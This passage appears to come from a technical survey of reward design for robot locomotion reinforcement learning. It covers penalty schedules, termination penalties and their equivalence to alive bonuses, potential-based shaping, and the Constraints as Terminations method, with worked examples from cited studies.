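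Later work ties the coefficient k to performance. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), k rises by 0.01 when a robot completes an episode without falling and with an average velocity error below 0.4 metres a second. Otherwise it drops by 0.01. Because the steps are equal, k rises on average only while more than half of the episodes succeed. A robot that starts falling often gets weaker penalties and another chance to practise. This doesn't teach it to fall on purpose, because the penalties weaken only in later episodes, whose rewards are not part of the current return.

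In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) made the changes to k larger during a streak. The first success raises k by one small step, the second in a row by two, and so on, so ten straight successes raise it by 55 steps instead of ten. Failures lower it in the same way. They trained one policy on 50 robots, including 23 humanoids, and report that the scheme made training faster and more stable, especially for humanoids. After 5 billion simulation steps, k averaged 0.88 across all the robots, so at least some finished training with penalties below full strength.

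A coefficient that stalls below 1 can mean that the objective is wrong. With the quadrupled penalties above, k would climb until falling earned more reward than staying upright, drop as the robots fell, and hover around 0.8. But the coefficient can also stall because the robot needs more practice or the task has become too hard. In Bohlinger and Peters's program the same coefficient also controls the terrain, the pushes and the variation in the robots' bodies, so an average of 0.88 doesn't identify the cause. A separate coefficient for the penalties would help to distinguish these explanations.

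The total reward in a training log can mislead too, since it may fall as k rises even while the gait improves. Periodically scoring the current policy with k = 1 shows whether it is ready for the full penalties. Changing k also makes the critic harder to train, because the same stride has a different value at each k. *Shape Your Body*, which uses Bohlinger and Peters's scheme, gives the critic k as an input.

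*Shape Your Body* also combines the schedule with clipping. Before the program multiplies everything by the length of the control step, its reward is

s = tracking reward + k × (0.05 + penalties)

step reward = max(0, s) + k × 0.05

where the two 0.05s are its alive rewards. At k = 0 only the tracking reward is left, which is never negative, so the beginner needs neither the clip nor the alive rewards. If k rises too fast, the robot might stop improving, but the clip and the second alive reward leave it no incentive to fall. The clip stays on at k = 1, however, so even a completed schedule leaves the robot with a clipped objective and not the plain weighted sum.

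The rule for ending episodes also changes with k. At first, an episode ends when the robot's body drops below 80 per cent of its normal standing height. This threshold shrinks as k grows and reaches zero at k = 1, when the penalties are at full strength and falling no longer ends the episode.

None of these studies trained the same robot on both a fast and a slow penalty schedule, so how quickly k can safely rise still has to be found by trial and error.

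### Supporting the robot instead of softening the reward

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, kept the penalty for effort high from the start and made walking physically easier. They used PPO to train simulated characters with two, four and six legs. A spring-like controller at the pelvis pushed against each character's sideways drift and pushed it forwards when it was slower than the target speed. The program gradually reduced both forces to zero.

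Without this help, and under the same reward, the characters typically learned to fall slowly or stand still. The reward consists of an alive bonus minus penalties for speed error, poor posture, sideways drift and effort. The published weights allow a rough comparison of standing still with the finished policies:

| Task | Alive bonus | Standing still, before posture, drift and effort | Finished policy, after effort only |
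|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking at 1 m/s | 4 | +1 | 3.2 |
| Biped running at 5 m/s | 7 | −8 | 5.3 |
| Humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s | 6 | +1.5 | 4.1 |
| Humanoid running at 5 m/s | 9 | −6 | 6.4 |

The finished policies earn several points per step, so walking and running score higher than falling under this formula. The unaided characters failed under the same formula, which is good evidence that a learning trap can occur with a walking body.

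The numbers may also explain why some characters fell slowly. The target speed starts at zero and rises by 2 metres a second every second. A biped that stands still in the running task therefore gets a positive reward for about 1.2 seconds, until the speed penalty exceeds the alive bonus of 7. If it falls around then, it collects the positive rewards and avoids the negative ones.

Yu and colleagues tested two ways of withdrawing the support. In the first, the program searched for the weakest support at which the current policy still earned 60 per cent of its original return. In the second, the support weakened by a quarter every three seconds within each attempt, and the whole range moved down once the character passed two tests. It had to stay balanced for at least six seconds and earn an average return of at least 70 per cent of what it had earned with full support. They added the return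 test because a character could pass the balance test by standing still. On the biped, the second method needed about half as much training data as the first.

Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a permanently lower penalty. With the effort weight cut from 0.4 to 0.1, the biped learned to walk without any support, but its motion was jerky. Its average effort was 5.96, compared with 2.98 for a biped trained with the support and the full penalty. Both figures come from runs without the separate term they used to make gaits symmetrical. They did not try raising the low penalty later, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty schedule would have worked as well as physical support.

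Support, like a penalty schedule, can change faster than the robot learns. Yu and colleagues warn that training can fail if the supporting forces shrink too quickly, so they made successive stages overlap. But slow withdrawal helps only if the character learns something it can still use without support. In one trial, they replaced the sideways spring with a wall on each side and gradually moved the walls apart. The character learned to lean on a wall, which reduced its penalty for falling. It leaned further as the gap widened, until the walls were too far apart to hold it up.

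## How large a termination penalty must be

Gentler penalties and physical support are used only early in training, but a termination penalty stays in the reward formula. The program subtracts a fixed number of points on the step when the robot fails. If that number is large enough, falling scores worse than staying up. Designers often guess how large it must be, even though they could calculate it from quantities they already know.

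### The size for the running example

The beginner in the running example loses 0.2 points per step, and γ is 0.99. If it stays up on a given step, it loses 0.2 now and can expect −20 from the next step onwards, which discounting turns into −19.8. If it falls on that step, it loses 0.2 plus the penalty P, and nothing follows. Falling therefore pays until P exceeds 19.8. For any robot with a negative continuation value V, the condition is

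P > −γV

The threshold is the same if the robot falls later. A beginner that falls after ten steps has a return of −1.9 − γ⁹P, which equals −20 when P is 19.8.

When the reward is −0.2 per step, a termination penalty of 2 does little to discourage falling. Even with the penalty, falling after ten steps is worth −3.7, while staying up is worth −20. To deter falling, the penalty has to be about 20, which matches the losses from about 99 steps, or two seconds, of clumsy walking.

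Unlike a finished penalty schedule, a termination penalty can repair an objective that ranks falling above walking. With penalties four times as large, the best gait loses 0.3 per step and has a return of −30, so a termination penalty above 29.7 makes walking the better policy. But the beginner now loses 1.7 per step, and staying up is worth −170 to it. Two different sizes are therefore relevant:

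| Penalties in the running example | Termination penalty that makes walking the best policy | Termination penalty that stops the beginner from gaining by a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 19.8 |
| Four times as large | 29.7 | 168.3 |

With the larger motion penalties and a termination penalty of 50, the objective favors walking over falling, but an untrained robot still learns to fall. A designer could raise the termination penalty to 170, or keep it at 50 and start with weak motion penalties that increase on a schedule. With the schedule, the robot would learn to walk while the motion penalties were weak, and the termination penalty of 50 would be enough to keep it walking after they reached full strength.

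These figures assume that the robot keeps losing points at the same rate while it falls. If it instead lets its motors go slack and loses nothing during the 25 steps (half a second) it takes to reach the ground, the penalty for the original beginner must be about 25.5, because discounting over that delay shrinks it.

### Why a bonus and a penalty can be the same thing

An alive bonus and a termination penalty look like opposite approaches, but each has an exact equivalent in the other form. Suppose the robot receives a bonus b on every step, including the one on which it fails. If it fails on step T, its return rises by

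b(1−γ^T)/(1−γ) = b/(1−γ) − γ^(T−1) × γb/(1−γ)

The first term on the right, b/(1−γ), is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect their ranking. The rest is what a penalty of γb/(1−γ) on step T would subtract after discounting by γ^(T−1). If the robot never fails, it gains b/(1−γ) and incurs no penalty. The bonus therefore ranks all policies exactly as the penalty does.

A bonus of b = 0.2 raises the beginner's step reward to zero and is equivalent to a penalty of 19.8, the threshold derived above. A bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 99. If the robot does not receive the bonus on the failing step, the equivalent penalty is b/(1−γ), which is 100 for a bonus of 1.

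The proof assumes that the program uses the critic's estimate in place of the rewards missing after a time-out, so that a time-out adds no penalty under either scheme. If the program instead treats those rewards as zero, the bonus stops at the time-out too, which is equivalent to penalizing the robot by γb/(1−γ) for reaching the time limit.

Because the bonus and the termination penalty are equivalent, switching from one to the other cannot get a robot that stands still to walk. With a bonus of 1, a gait that falls every four seconds is worth 107 and standing still is worth 120. With no bonus and a penalty of 99, they are worth 7 and 20, so standing still is worth 13 more in both cases.

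Both changes also preserve the designer's ranking of policies that never fall, unlike clipping and the product formula. A termination penalty changes only how policies that fall compare with each other and with policies that never fall.

### Bounds that hold for any policy

The calculation for the beginner needs the continuation value, which changes as the robot learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty size that depends only on the range of the rewards and on how long a failure takes.

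They call a state irrecoverable if the robot has not failed yet but no sequence of actions can save it, for example because it has tipped too far to catch itself. They assume that failure follows within H steps of entering such a state, whatever the robot does. They also assume that the physics is deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result) and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. After failing, the robot stays in the failed state forever and loses C at every step.

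The proof compares two extremes. A robot that makes a fatal move can earn at most r_max for H steps, and then loses C per step. A robot that stays safe earns at least r_min per step forever. The safe move is better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Losing C per step forever after a fall is the same as a single penalty of γC/(1−γ) on the failing step. If rewards in the running example range from −0.2 to 0.6, the required penalty depends on the length of a fall:

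| Steps from losing balance to failure | Time at 50 steps a second | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 28 |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 42 |
| 50 | 1 s | 71 |

Any penalty above these values makes every safe action better than every fatal one under the best policy. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst case, in which a falling robot earns the maximum reward until it hits the ground and a safe robot earns the minimum forever. It can also be very large. If r_min is −5 because a violent movement can lose 5 points in a step, the sufficient penalty for a half-second fall rises to about 650. With squared penalties, there is no r_min unless the designer caps them. Thomas and colleagues' program uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and recalculates C after each episode.

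Real training is not deterministic. Pushes, sensor noise and PPO's own random actions mean that even a careful robot sometimes falls. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, treat this case for tasks that end at a goal and have no discounting. They look for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task reward is, and arrive at

(r_max − r_min) × D/K

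or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy which eventually finishes can take to do so. K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions fully determine the outcome and approaches 0 as chance takes over, so the less control an agent has, the larger the penalty must be.

The paper's smallest example has the same structure as the falling robot problem. An agent loses 1 point per step, and it starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from the goal. Unless the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2 points, the agent walks into it because that is the quickest way to stop losing points.

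The formula does not carry over directly to open-ended walking, where no goal ends the episode and D has no limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a patch of lava, where a random move replaced a quarter of the agent's actions. Larger penalties slowed learning. This is a reason not to pick an enormous penalty just to be safe, although a grid world result is weak evidence of how much an oversized penalty would slow a walking robot's learning.

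They also offer a way to avoid choosing the size of the penalty. Their program records the lowest and highest values the critic has estimated so far, and replaces the reward on a failing step with the lowest minus the highest. For the beginner, with estimates between −20 and 0, the failing step gets −20, the same as staying up. Once the robot walks well and the highest estimate reaches 60, the failing step gets −80.

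### Sizes in use, and the effect of the step length

Published termination penalties are hard to compare because many programs multiply every reward term by the length of the control step. For terms that apply at every step, this keeps the total per second roughly constant when the control rate changes. But a termination penalty applies only once per episode, so the multiplication shrinks it. With a step of 0.02 seconds, a penalty weight of 200 subtracts 4 points from the reward.

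This scaling is harmless at a fixed control rate, because everything shrinks together, but it causes trouble when the rate changes. If a designer gives the termination penalty a weight of 20, just enough for the beginner, and then doubles the control rate to 100 steps a second, γ must also rise to about 0.995 to keep the robot looking equally far ahead in seconds. The losses per second are unchanged, but the penalty for a fall has halved, so the beginner again scores better by falling. The weight would now have to be about 40 to prevent this.

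Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* by dividing the fall term by the step length before the program multiplies the term by that length. A fall therefore subtracts exactly 4 points at any control rate. The team trained a Unitree Go2W, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, to back away when the ground gives way beneath it.

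In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) give a termination penalty a weight of 10. The penalty is one of 21 terms in a conventional reward for the Unitree Go2. They use this reward as a baseline for their own method, which adds a controller's recorded movements to the training data. The penalty in *RuN*, mentioned earlier, is 200.

The three penalties are comparable when each is expressed in the same units as the other weights in its own reward. The last column divides each penalty by 99 to give the largest steady loss per step that it can outweigh, assuming γ = 0.99.

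| Robot | Termination penalty | Steady loss per step it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, Xing and colleagues | 10 | 0.10 |
| Go2W, Kadokawa and colleagues | 200 | 2.0 |
| G1, *RuN* | 200 | 2.0 |

The Go2 probably stays on its feet because of its large positive rewards, not the termination penalty of 10. A robot that perfectly follows a command to walk at 0.5 metres a second earns about 12 points per step before penalties, so it loses more by missing one more step of good walking than it does from the termination penalty. Early in training, a net loss of 0.2 points per step would be enough to make falling better than continuing, despite the penalty. The large positive rewards have to prevent that loss. They include 1 point for keeping the body at the right height and 0.42 for keeping the joints near a standard pose, both of which a robot can earn without walking.

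The Go2W has a similar hidden bonus, a term that gives 4 points per step for a level body. By the equivalence above, this counts as much as a termination penalty of almost 400, twice the one in the formula. To know how strongly a reward discourages falling, a designer has to add up every term that the robot earns just by being upright.

### The step on which the robot fails

Programs also differ in what a robot receives on the failing step itself. Daneshmand and colleagues list three conventions in a single study:

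- HalfCheetah loses an extra point, under a failure condition that the researchers added to the standard version.
- The Go1 receives 0, because it loses its healthy bonus and the program clips the total.
- Ant still receives its healthy bonus of 1, minus the usual charges for effort and contact.

In ordinary training these differences are small. HalfCheetah's lost point is equivalent to an alive bonus of about 0.01 per step, and Ant's extra bonus lowers its equivalent penalty from 100 to 99. The differences matter more in Daneshmand and colleagues' method. If its recovery controller fails to save the robot, the program calculates the value of the whole rescue attempt from the reward on the failing step alone. The value of a failed rescue can then be slightly positive on Ant, while on the Go1 it is zero.

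In Isaac Lab, the alive term gives no reward on the failing step. One of the two termination terms adds up all the failure conditions that the designer has selected, so if a robot's body touches the ground on the same step as its tilt passes the limit, the robot is penalized twice. If a failure coincides with the time limit, this term applies no penalty.

### The dispute over bonuses and penalties

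Kyle Morgenstein, a robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, advises designers to keep the net reward positive by adding an alive bonus. In a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, he said he often sees people rely on a termination penalty instead, which he finds much harder to reason about and tune.

Morgenstein suggests that large termination penalties may also affect how humanoids walk. In a video of a humanoid parkour policy, the robot keeps taking small, hesitant steps to steady itself. Morgenstein points out that falling usually carries the largest penalty in the reward, so a robot may learn to put staying upright above everything else. He offers this only as a possible explanation. The smoother robot he compares it with learned from recordings of human movement, which could account for the difference by itself.

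If a penalty of 99 makes timid steps the best policy, a bonus of 1 does too, because the two rank every gait identically. So timidity can only be an argument against a large incentive to stay up, whether penalty or bonus. In practice, the choice between them may still influence the size of the incentive. A designer who adds just enough bonus to bring the beginner's reward above zero adds the equivalent of a penalty of about 20, while one who picks a large round number as the penalty for a fall can easily go far beyond that.

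The remaining difference between a bonus and the matching penalty is in learning, and it is smaller than it looks. Under the bonus, the correct value of every state is b/(1−γ) higher. If each critic has learned its own values correctly, both give every action the same advantage, and PPO updates the policy in the same way. A fall then has the same effect whether it brings a 99-point penalty or ends a series of one-point bonuses that the critic's value estimate had included.

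The bonus and the penalty have different effects before the critic has learned this. A new critic's estimates are close to zero. With a penalty of 99, the beginner's first fall gives −99.2, and PPO immediately makes the actions that led to it less likely. With a bonus of 1, the failing step gives +0.8, like every other step, and falling looks bad only as the critic learns how much staying up is worth. A penalty therefore discourages falls sooner. It can also dominate early learning because, according to Morgenstein, the terms with the largest magnitudes produce the largest errors in the critic, and the robot learns those first. A robot with a huge penalty would learn to avoid falling before it learned much about walking. Testing whether this matters would require training the same robot once with a bonus and once with a penalty of matching size.

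Morgenstein's complaint about tuning holds up well. A designer can read the beginner's average step reward, −0.2, from the training log and add a bonus a little above 0.2. The matching termination penalty also depends on the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles the penalty, from 19.8 to 39.8, but doesn't change the bonus.

Penalties also have advantages. Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid so that the task reward would not also contain a hidden safety objective. The reward then measures how well the robot moves, the penalty sets how much a fall matters, and the designer can change either one separately. Their formula also gives the size of the penalty, so they had little to tune. They report far fewer failures than several other safe-learning methods at comparable performance, but their method also learns a model of the robot's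 physics to look ahead, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference.

Unlike a bonus, a penalty can also be limited to failures and vary in size with the kind of failure. A bonus stops whenever the episode ends, so the robot loses the same amount whether it stumbles, collides or reaches its destination. In a task that ends on success, this leads to the delays seen in the grid worlds. The penalty's advantage disappears when the robot is supposed to walk indefinitely and can fail in only one way.

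### Letting the critic set the value of a failure

Kobayashi's method, which values a failure at the critic's estimate of continuing minus a margin, removes the need to choose a size. The margin comes from imagining that a failed robot slides gradually into a state where it receives the same reward forever. At γ = 0.99 and with his standard settings, it is roughly an eighth of the sum of two gaps:

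- the difference between the critic's estimates for the states before and after the failing step
- the difference between the estimate before that step and the value of receiving the failing step's reward forever

Both gaps are zero if nothing unusual happens when the episode ends. The beginner in the running example loses 0.2 on every step, including the last, so the margin is zero and falling is worth −20, the same as staying up. Falling is no longer favored, but it isn't discouraged either. If the robot lands hard and loses 1 point on the failing step instead, receiving −1 forever would be worth −100. The second gap is then 80, the margin is about 10, and the fall is worth about −31.

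This design keeps the method from penalizing a robot that reaches the time limit while walking steadily, which mattered because the simulations did not distinguish time-outs from failures. It also makes the size of the penalty change with the critic's estimates, so a designer has no fixed formula for calculating which of two policies training would favor.

Kobayashi also tested a simpler alternative, which ignores failures and uses the critic's estimate as if the episode had gone on. This treats every fall as a time-out. The average scores on the double pendulum, including those given earlier, were:

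| Algorithm and rewards | Failure worth zero | Failure ignored | Kobayashi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based, positive | 5,501 | 1,031 | 8,003 |
| PPO-based, negative | 36 | 61 | 6,020 |
| SAC-based, positive | 8,662 | 9,357 | 9,358 |
| SAC-based, negative | 36 | 6,443 | 8,132 |

Removing the reward for failing was enough for the SAC-based algorithm to learn. The PPO-based algorithm also needed failure to look worse than continuing, and it did badly when failures were ignored, even with positive rewards. Scores varied widely between the 12 runs, often with standard deviations of several thousand points, so the smaller differences mean little.

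The method can lower scores in tasks where ending an episode is good or harmless. In one negative-reward version of a task where an arm reaches for a target, the PPO-based algorithm scored −11.4 with the method and −8.6 with the usual value of zero. Kobayashi attributes such drops to excessive exploration. On a two-legged walker with its standard reward, the three treatments gave similar results, which suggests that the method helps mainly when the reward has the wrong sign.

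Ignoring failures can go wrong on real hardware. On the chain of motorised joints, the policy trained this way kept exceeding the current limit because neither the reward nor anything else in its training penalised high current. Only the version with the margin learned to swing the chain in a coordinated way while keeping the current down.

### Why reward shaping cannot remove the incentive

One well-known way of adding guidance to a reward is safe in the sense that it never changes which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

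γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Potentials might be high for a balanced posture and low for a precarious one, so that the robot gains points as soon as it steadies itself. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential after a failure is zero, this is just −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot started and not on anything it did. All policies shift by the same amount and keep their order.

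The same guarantee makes this kind of shaping useless against a true incentive to fall. Suppose a designer gives every upright state a potential of 60 and the fallen state 0. A fall now loses an extra 60 points, three times the penalty the beginner needs. But the reward for each upright step also changes by 0.99 × 60 − 60, or −0.6. The beginner now loses 0.8 points per step, so staying up is worth −80, while falling at once is worth −60.2. Falling is still better by 19.8 points, as it was before shaping.

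The theorem also shows that Kobayashi's remark about offsets leaves out a reward at termination. A potential of −b/(1−γ) for every upright state adds b to each ordinary step, like an alive bonus, but it also adds b/(1−γ) when the robot falls. This reward equals all the future bonuses the robot misses by falling, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An alive bonus discourages falling because it doesn't include this reward.

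When shaping appears to have stopped a robot from falling, the cause may be a programming error. If the program calculates the potential of a fallen robot from its pose, instead of setting it to zero, the last shaping term no longer cancels. A negative potential then acts as a termination penalty, and a positive one acts as a reward for falling.

Correct shaping can still help a robot stuck in a learning trap, because it gives a new critic useful signals before the critic's own estimates are accurate. In the example above, each early fall loses 60 points while the critic still estimates the value of staying up at zero, so PPO discourages falling at first. The effect fades as that estimate approaches the true value of −80. If the robot hasn't found a better gait by then, it goes back to falling.

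## When termination itself enforces the constraints

The fixes so far try to make the end of an episode unattractive. A designer can also end an episode to punish other faults. If a robot earns a good reward by walking, the prospect of losing it can keep torques, joint speeds and impacts within limits, so the reward formula no longer needs penalty terms for them. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method called Constraints as Terminations.

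### How breaking a limit costs future reward

At each control step, the program measures how far the robot exceeds each of its limits. It converts the excess into a number δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot loses all reward from that step on. It doesn't draw lots to decide. It multiplies the rewards by the probability of keeping them, which gives the same result on average:

G = (1−δ₁)r₁ + γ(1−δ₁)(1−δ₂)r₂ + γ²(1−δ₁)(1−δ₂)(1−δ₃)r₃ + …

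A δ of 0.5 on the first step halves the whole return. The simulation continues without a reset, so the robot can still learn how to get back within its limits.

The change to PPO takes only a few lines. The program multiplies the step reward by 1−δ, and stores δ where it would normally store a 0 or 1 for whether the episode ended. The critic's target for a step then becomes

(1−δ)(r + γV(s′))

The formula for δ takes the worst violation at that step:

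δ = the largest, over all limits, of p × min(1, excess / largest recent excess)

The excess is zero when the robot is within the limit. The largest recent excess is a moving average of the worst violation in each batch of experience, and p is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. Suppose a joint may apply 3 newton-metres of torque, p is 0.25 and the largest recent excess is 2. A torque of 3.5 exceeds the limit by 0.5, so δ is about 0.06. If the robot improves until its largest recent excess is only 0.5, the same torque gives a δ of 0.25, so enforcement becomes stricter without any change by the designer.

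Chane-Sane and colleagues divide the limits into hard and soft ones. Hard limits have p = 1 and cover the force on each foot and collisions of the knees or body. Soft limits cover the rest, including torque, joint speed and posture, and their p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A robot can break a soft limit and keep at least three quarters of its future reward, so it will break one when the gain is large enough. Even a hard limit is not absolute, because δ reaches 1 only at the largest recent excess.

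### Results on a real quadruped

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained policies for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits. In simulation on flat ground, the robots exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for an existing method that adds constraint terms to the training objective. They also received more reward for following commands, 683 against 593.

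The robot learned nothing under two stricter versions. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other used the graded formula with p = 1 for every limit. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives any reward to learn from. Positive clipping causes a similar problem, because all clumsy movements earn zero.

On the real robot, they tested three versions on stairs climbed forwards, stairs climbed sideways, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle:

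| Version | Average success | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Command tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Tracking as a reward, style limits active everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first two versions enforced limits on style, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. Enforcing those limits everywhere made the platform especially hard, since the robot has to tilt to climb it.

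The first two versions differed most on the sideways stairs, where the robot succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time with tracking as a reward and 85 per cent with tracking as a constraint. With tracking as a reward, the robot often stood still instead of walking over the stairs, which lost some tracking reward but put none of the future reward at risk. When tracking is a constraint, not following the command also raises δ, so standing still puts future reward at risk.

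### Why the future has to be worth having

*CaT* assumes that rewards are never negative. Its own task reward meets this condition because the usual velocity-tracking terms are positive and the limits replace the penalties. Chane-Sane and colleagues say the assumption loses no generality as long as the reward has a lower bound. A designer can make any such reward non-negative by adding a constant, but that constant is an alive bonus and changes which policy scores highest.

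*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the same kind of scaled reward. Adding a constant κ to the reward at every step raises the expected return by κ/(1−γ) times a survival probability, which is the chance that the robot still has its reward at a step drawn at random, with earlier steps more likely. If a robot's worst step reward is −5, the designer has to add 5 to every step. With that bonus, standing still earns more than walking in the earlier comparison once walking carries a δ above about 0.08 per cent on every step.

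Without such a constant, the method can reward violations. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 in task reward on one step and loses 0.8 in penalties, for a total of −0.3. If it breaks a limit and δ is 0.5, the program halves this total to −0.15, so the violation raises the robot's reward by 0.15. The program also halves all later rewards. If every later step would also total −0.3, one violation raises the return from −30 to −15, and breaking the limit on every step raises it to −0.3.

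The beginner and the skilled gait from the running example respond in opposite ways to a violation that continues at every step:

| δ on every step | Beginner, −0.2 per step | Skilled gait, +0.6 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.05 | −3.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even the mildest setting, 0.05, removes most of the beginner's expected losses. The beginner can get this benefit without falling, just by continuing to strain a joint or move too fast. A reward that is net-negative early in training would therefore teach it to break the limits that the method is supposed to enforce.

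A termination penalty cannot stop the robot from learning to fall if the designer puts the penalty inside the step reward. When δ is 1, the program multiplies the whole step reward by zero, including the penalty.

### The argument against penalties

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, October 2026) describes the problem in a robot trained for work on the Moon. The robot, a Unitree Go2 with a six-jointed arm, has to bring its gripper to a commanded position and orientation under one sixth of Earth's gravity. The researchers used Constraints as Terminations to limit torque, joint speed, body speed, slipping and impacts. They also wanted the robot to save power and move smoothly, which designers usually encourage with penalties.

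They argue that penalties are "actively counterproductive" in this method. Let ψ be a quantity the designer wants to keep low, such as joint power, and λ its weight. A step that earns r⁺ in task reward then has a scaled reward of

(1−δ)r⁺ − (1−δ)λψ

Breaking a limit raises δ, which shrinks the penalty until it disappears at δ = 1. Power rises with torque and joint speed, which the limits are meant to restrain, so the penalty on power is reduced just when the robot is straining its joints. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace every penalty with a bounded positive reward, exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as ψ grows. The reward is 1 when ψ is zero and never drops below 0.

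The argument is right about the discount but leaves out the rest of the return. With the future included, a step is worth

(1−δ)(r⁺ − λψ + γV(s′))

Raising δ increases this value only if the sum in the second bracket is negative. If the earlier step, with 0.5 in task reward and 0.8 in penalties, is followed by the skilled gait, with a continuation value of 60, the sum is −0.3 + 59.4 = 59.1. Breaking a limit with δ = 0.5 then avoids 0.4 in penalties but lowers the value by about 30 points overall. Penalties of ordinary size therefore don't make violations attractive for a robot that already walks well.

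Even when the sum is positive, one more unit of ψ lowers the reward by (1−δ)λ instead of λ, so a robot that is breaking a limit anyway gains less by saving power on that step. But the same factor also shrinks the task reward and the future reward, so the best action among those with the same δ doesn't change, although the learning signal is weaker.

Bounded positive rewards don't remove this discount either. The program also multiplies exp(−ψ/μ) by 1−δ, so at δ = 1 the robot's power use doesn't affect its reward, just as with a penalty. But bounded positive rewards do keep the sum in the bracket from going negative, so a higher δ can never raise the return from the same movements. This matters most for robots early in training and those whose best gait still has a negative reward.

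Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not compare the two forms experimentally. They trained one policy with all the limits and three with some of the limits removed, and all four used positive rewards. An earlier version of the project, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025), had already replaced the power penalty with a positive reward, so comparing the two versions doesn't show the effect of that change either.

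The 2026 experiments show that the limits work alongside positive rewards. With all of them active, the robot exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent without the soft limits. It never broke a hard limit in 5,000 test episodes. The body-speed limit was much less effective, and the robot exceeded it 11.6 per cent of the time. To reach the most distant targets, the robot had to cover 2.5 metres in ten seconds, which the limit of 0.25 metres a second allowed only if it moved at that speed throughout. The reward for reaching the target evidently outweighed the future reward lost by exceeding the limit.

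### What all-positive rewards change

A positive reward for low power consists of an alive bonus and a penalty. With a weight of w,

w × exp(−ψ/μ) = w − w(1 − exp(−ψ/μ))

The first w is a constant the robot receives on every step, and the rest is a penalty that cannot exceed w. Each penalty a designer converts this way therefore adds its own alive bonus. The conversion makes two separate changes, and a designer could get the same reward by capping the penalties and adding an explicit bonus.

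In the lunar robot's reward, the two power terms and two smoothness terms have a combined weight of 1.15. A robot that holds still receives all of it, because motionless joints use no mechanical power and constant commands are perfectly smooth. If it stands securely, it also gets between 0.2 and 0.4 for stability, which brings its total to a little over a fifth of the maximum of 6.55. The term for reaching the target has a weight of 5, so the robot still has a strong incentive to move, but a reward with a dozen converted penalties could easily favour standing still.

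Limits make standing still more attractive because δ acts almost exactly like a chance of falling. Even without a bonus, a 2 per cent chance of falling per step was enough to make standing better than walking. For a soft limit with p = 0.25, δ reaches 2 per cent when the robot exceeds the limit by only 8 per cent of the largest recent excess.

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, found an extreme case in simulated spacecraft docking. Near the docking port the craft had to stay below 0.05 metres a second, and breaking this limit could bring a δ of up to 0.3. Just outside the port it could collect nearly the full reward at no risk. They calculate that hovering there is better than occupying the port with a constant δ whenever it earns more than

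(1−δ)(1−γ) / (1−γ+γδ)

of the reward inside. At δ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, this is only 2.3 per cent. Craft trained with Constraints as Terminations respected the limits 99.4 per cent of the time, but in only 0.4 per cent of episodes did they spend at least a tenth of the time in position at the port. None completed the docking.

Arora and colleagues added a second critic that learns only from whether the craft is correctly docked, and they did not scale its rewards by δ. The craft then docked in 91 per cent of episodes, and compliance fell slightly, to 98.8 per cent. Arora and colleagues say robots following velocity commands don't have this problem because they have no final position to enter. A similar conflict can still arise when a walking robot can follow a command only by breaking a limit. This may have happened in a mild form when Solo-12 did not take the stairs sideways.

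Bounded terms also give bad and very bad movements nearly the same reward, as the exponentiated costs did on the pendulum. For the lunar robot's legs, the power term has a weight of 0.5 and μ is 450 watts. Going from 0 to 450 watts lowers the reward by 0.32, but going from 450 to 900, the motors' nominal peak, lowers it by only another 0.12. The smoothness term flattens much sooner. If a joint's action jumps by 1 between steps, the robot keeps 1.8 per cent of that joint's smoothness reward, and if it jumps by 2, it keeps 0.03 per cent. Halving a jump of 2 therefore earns the robot almost no extra reward. The limits on torque and joint speed have to restrain such movements instead, but δ depends only on the worst violation, so breaking several limits at once raises it no more than breaking the worst one alone.

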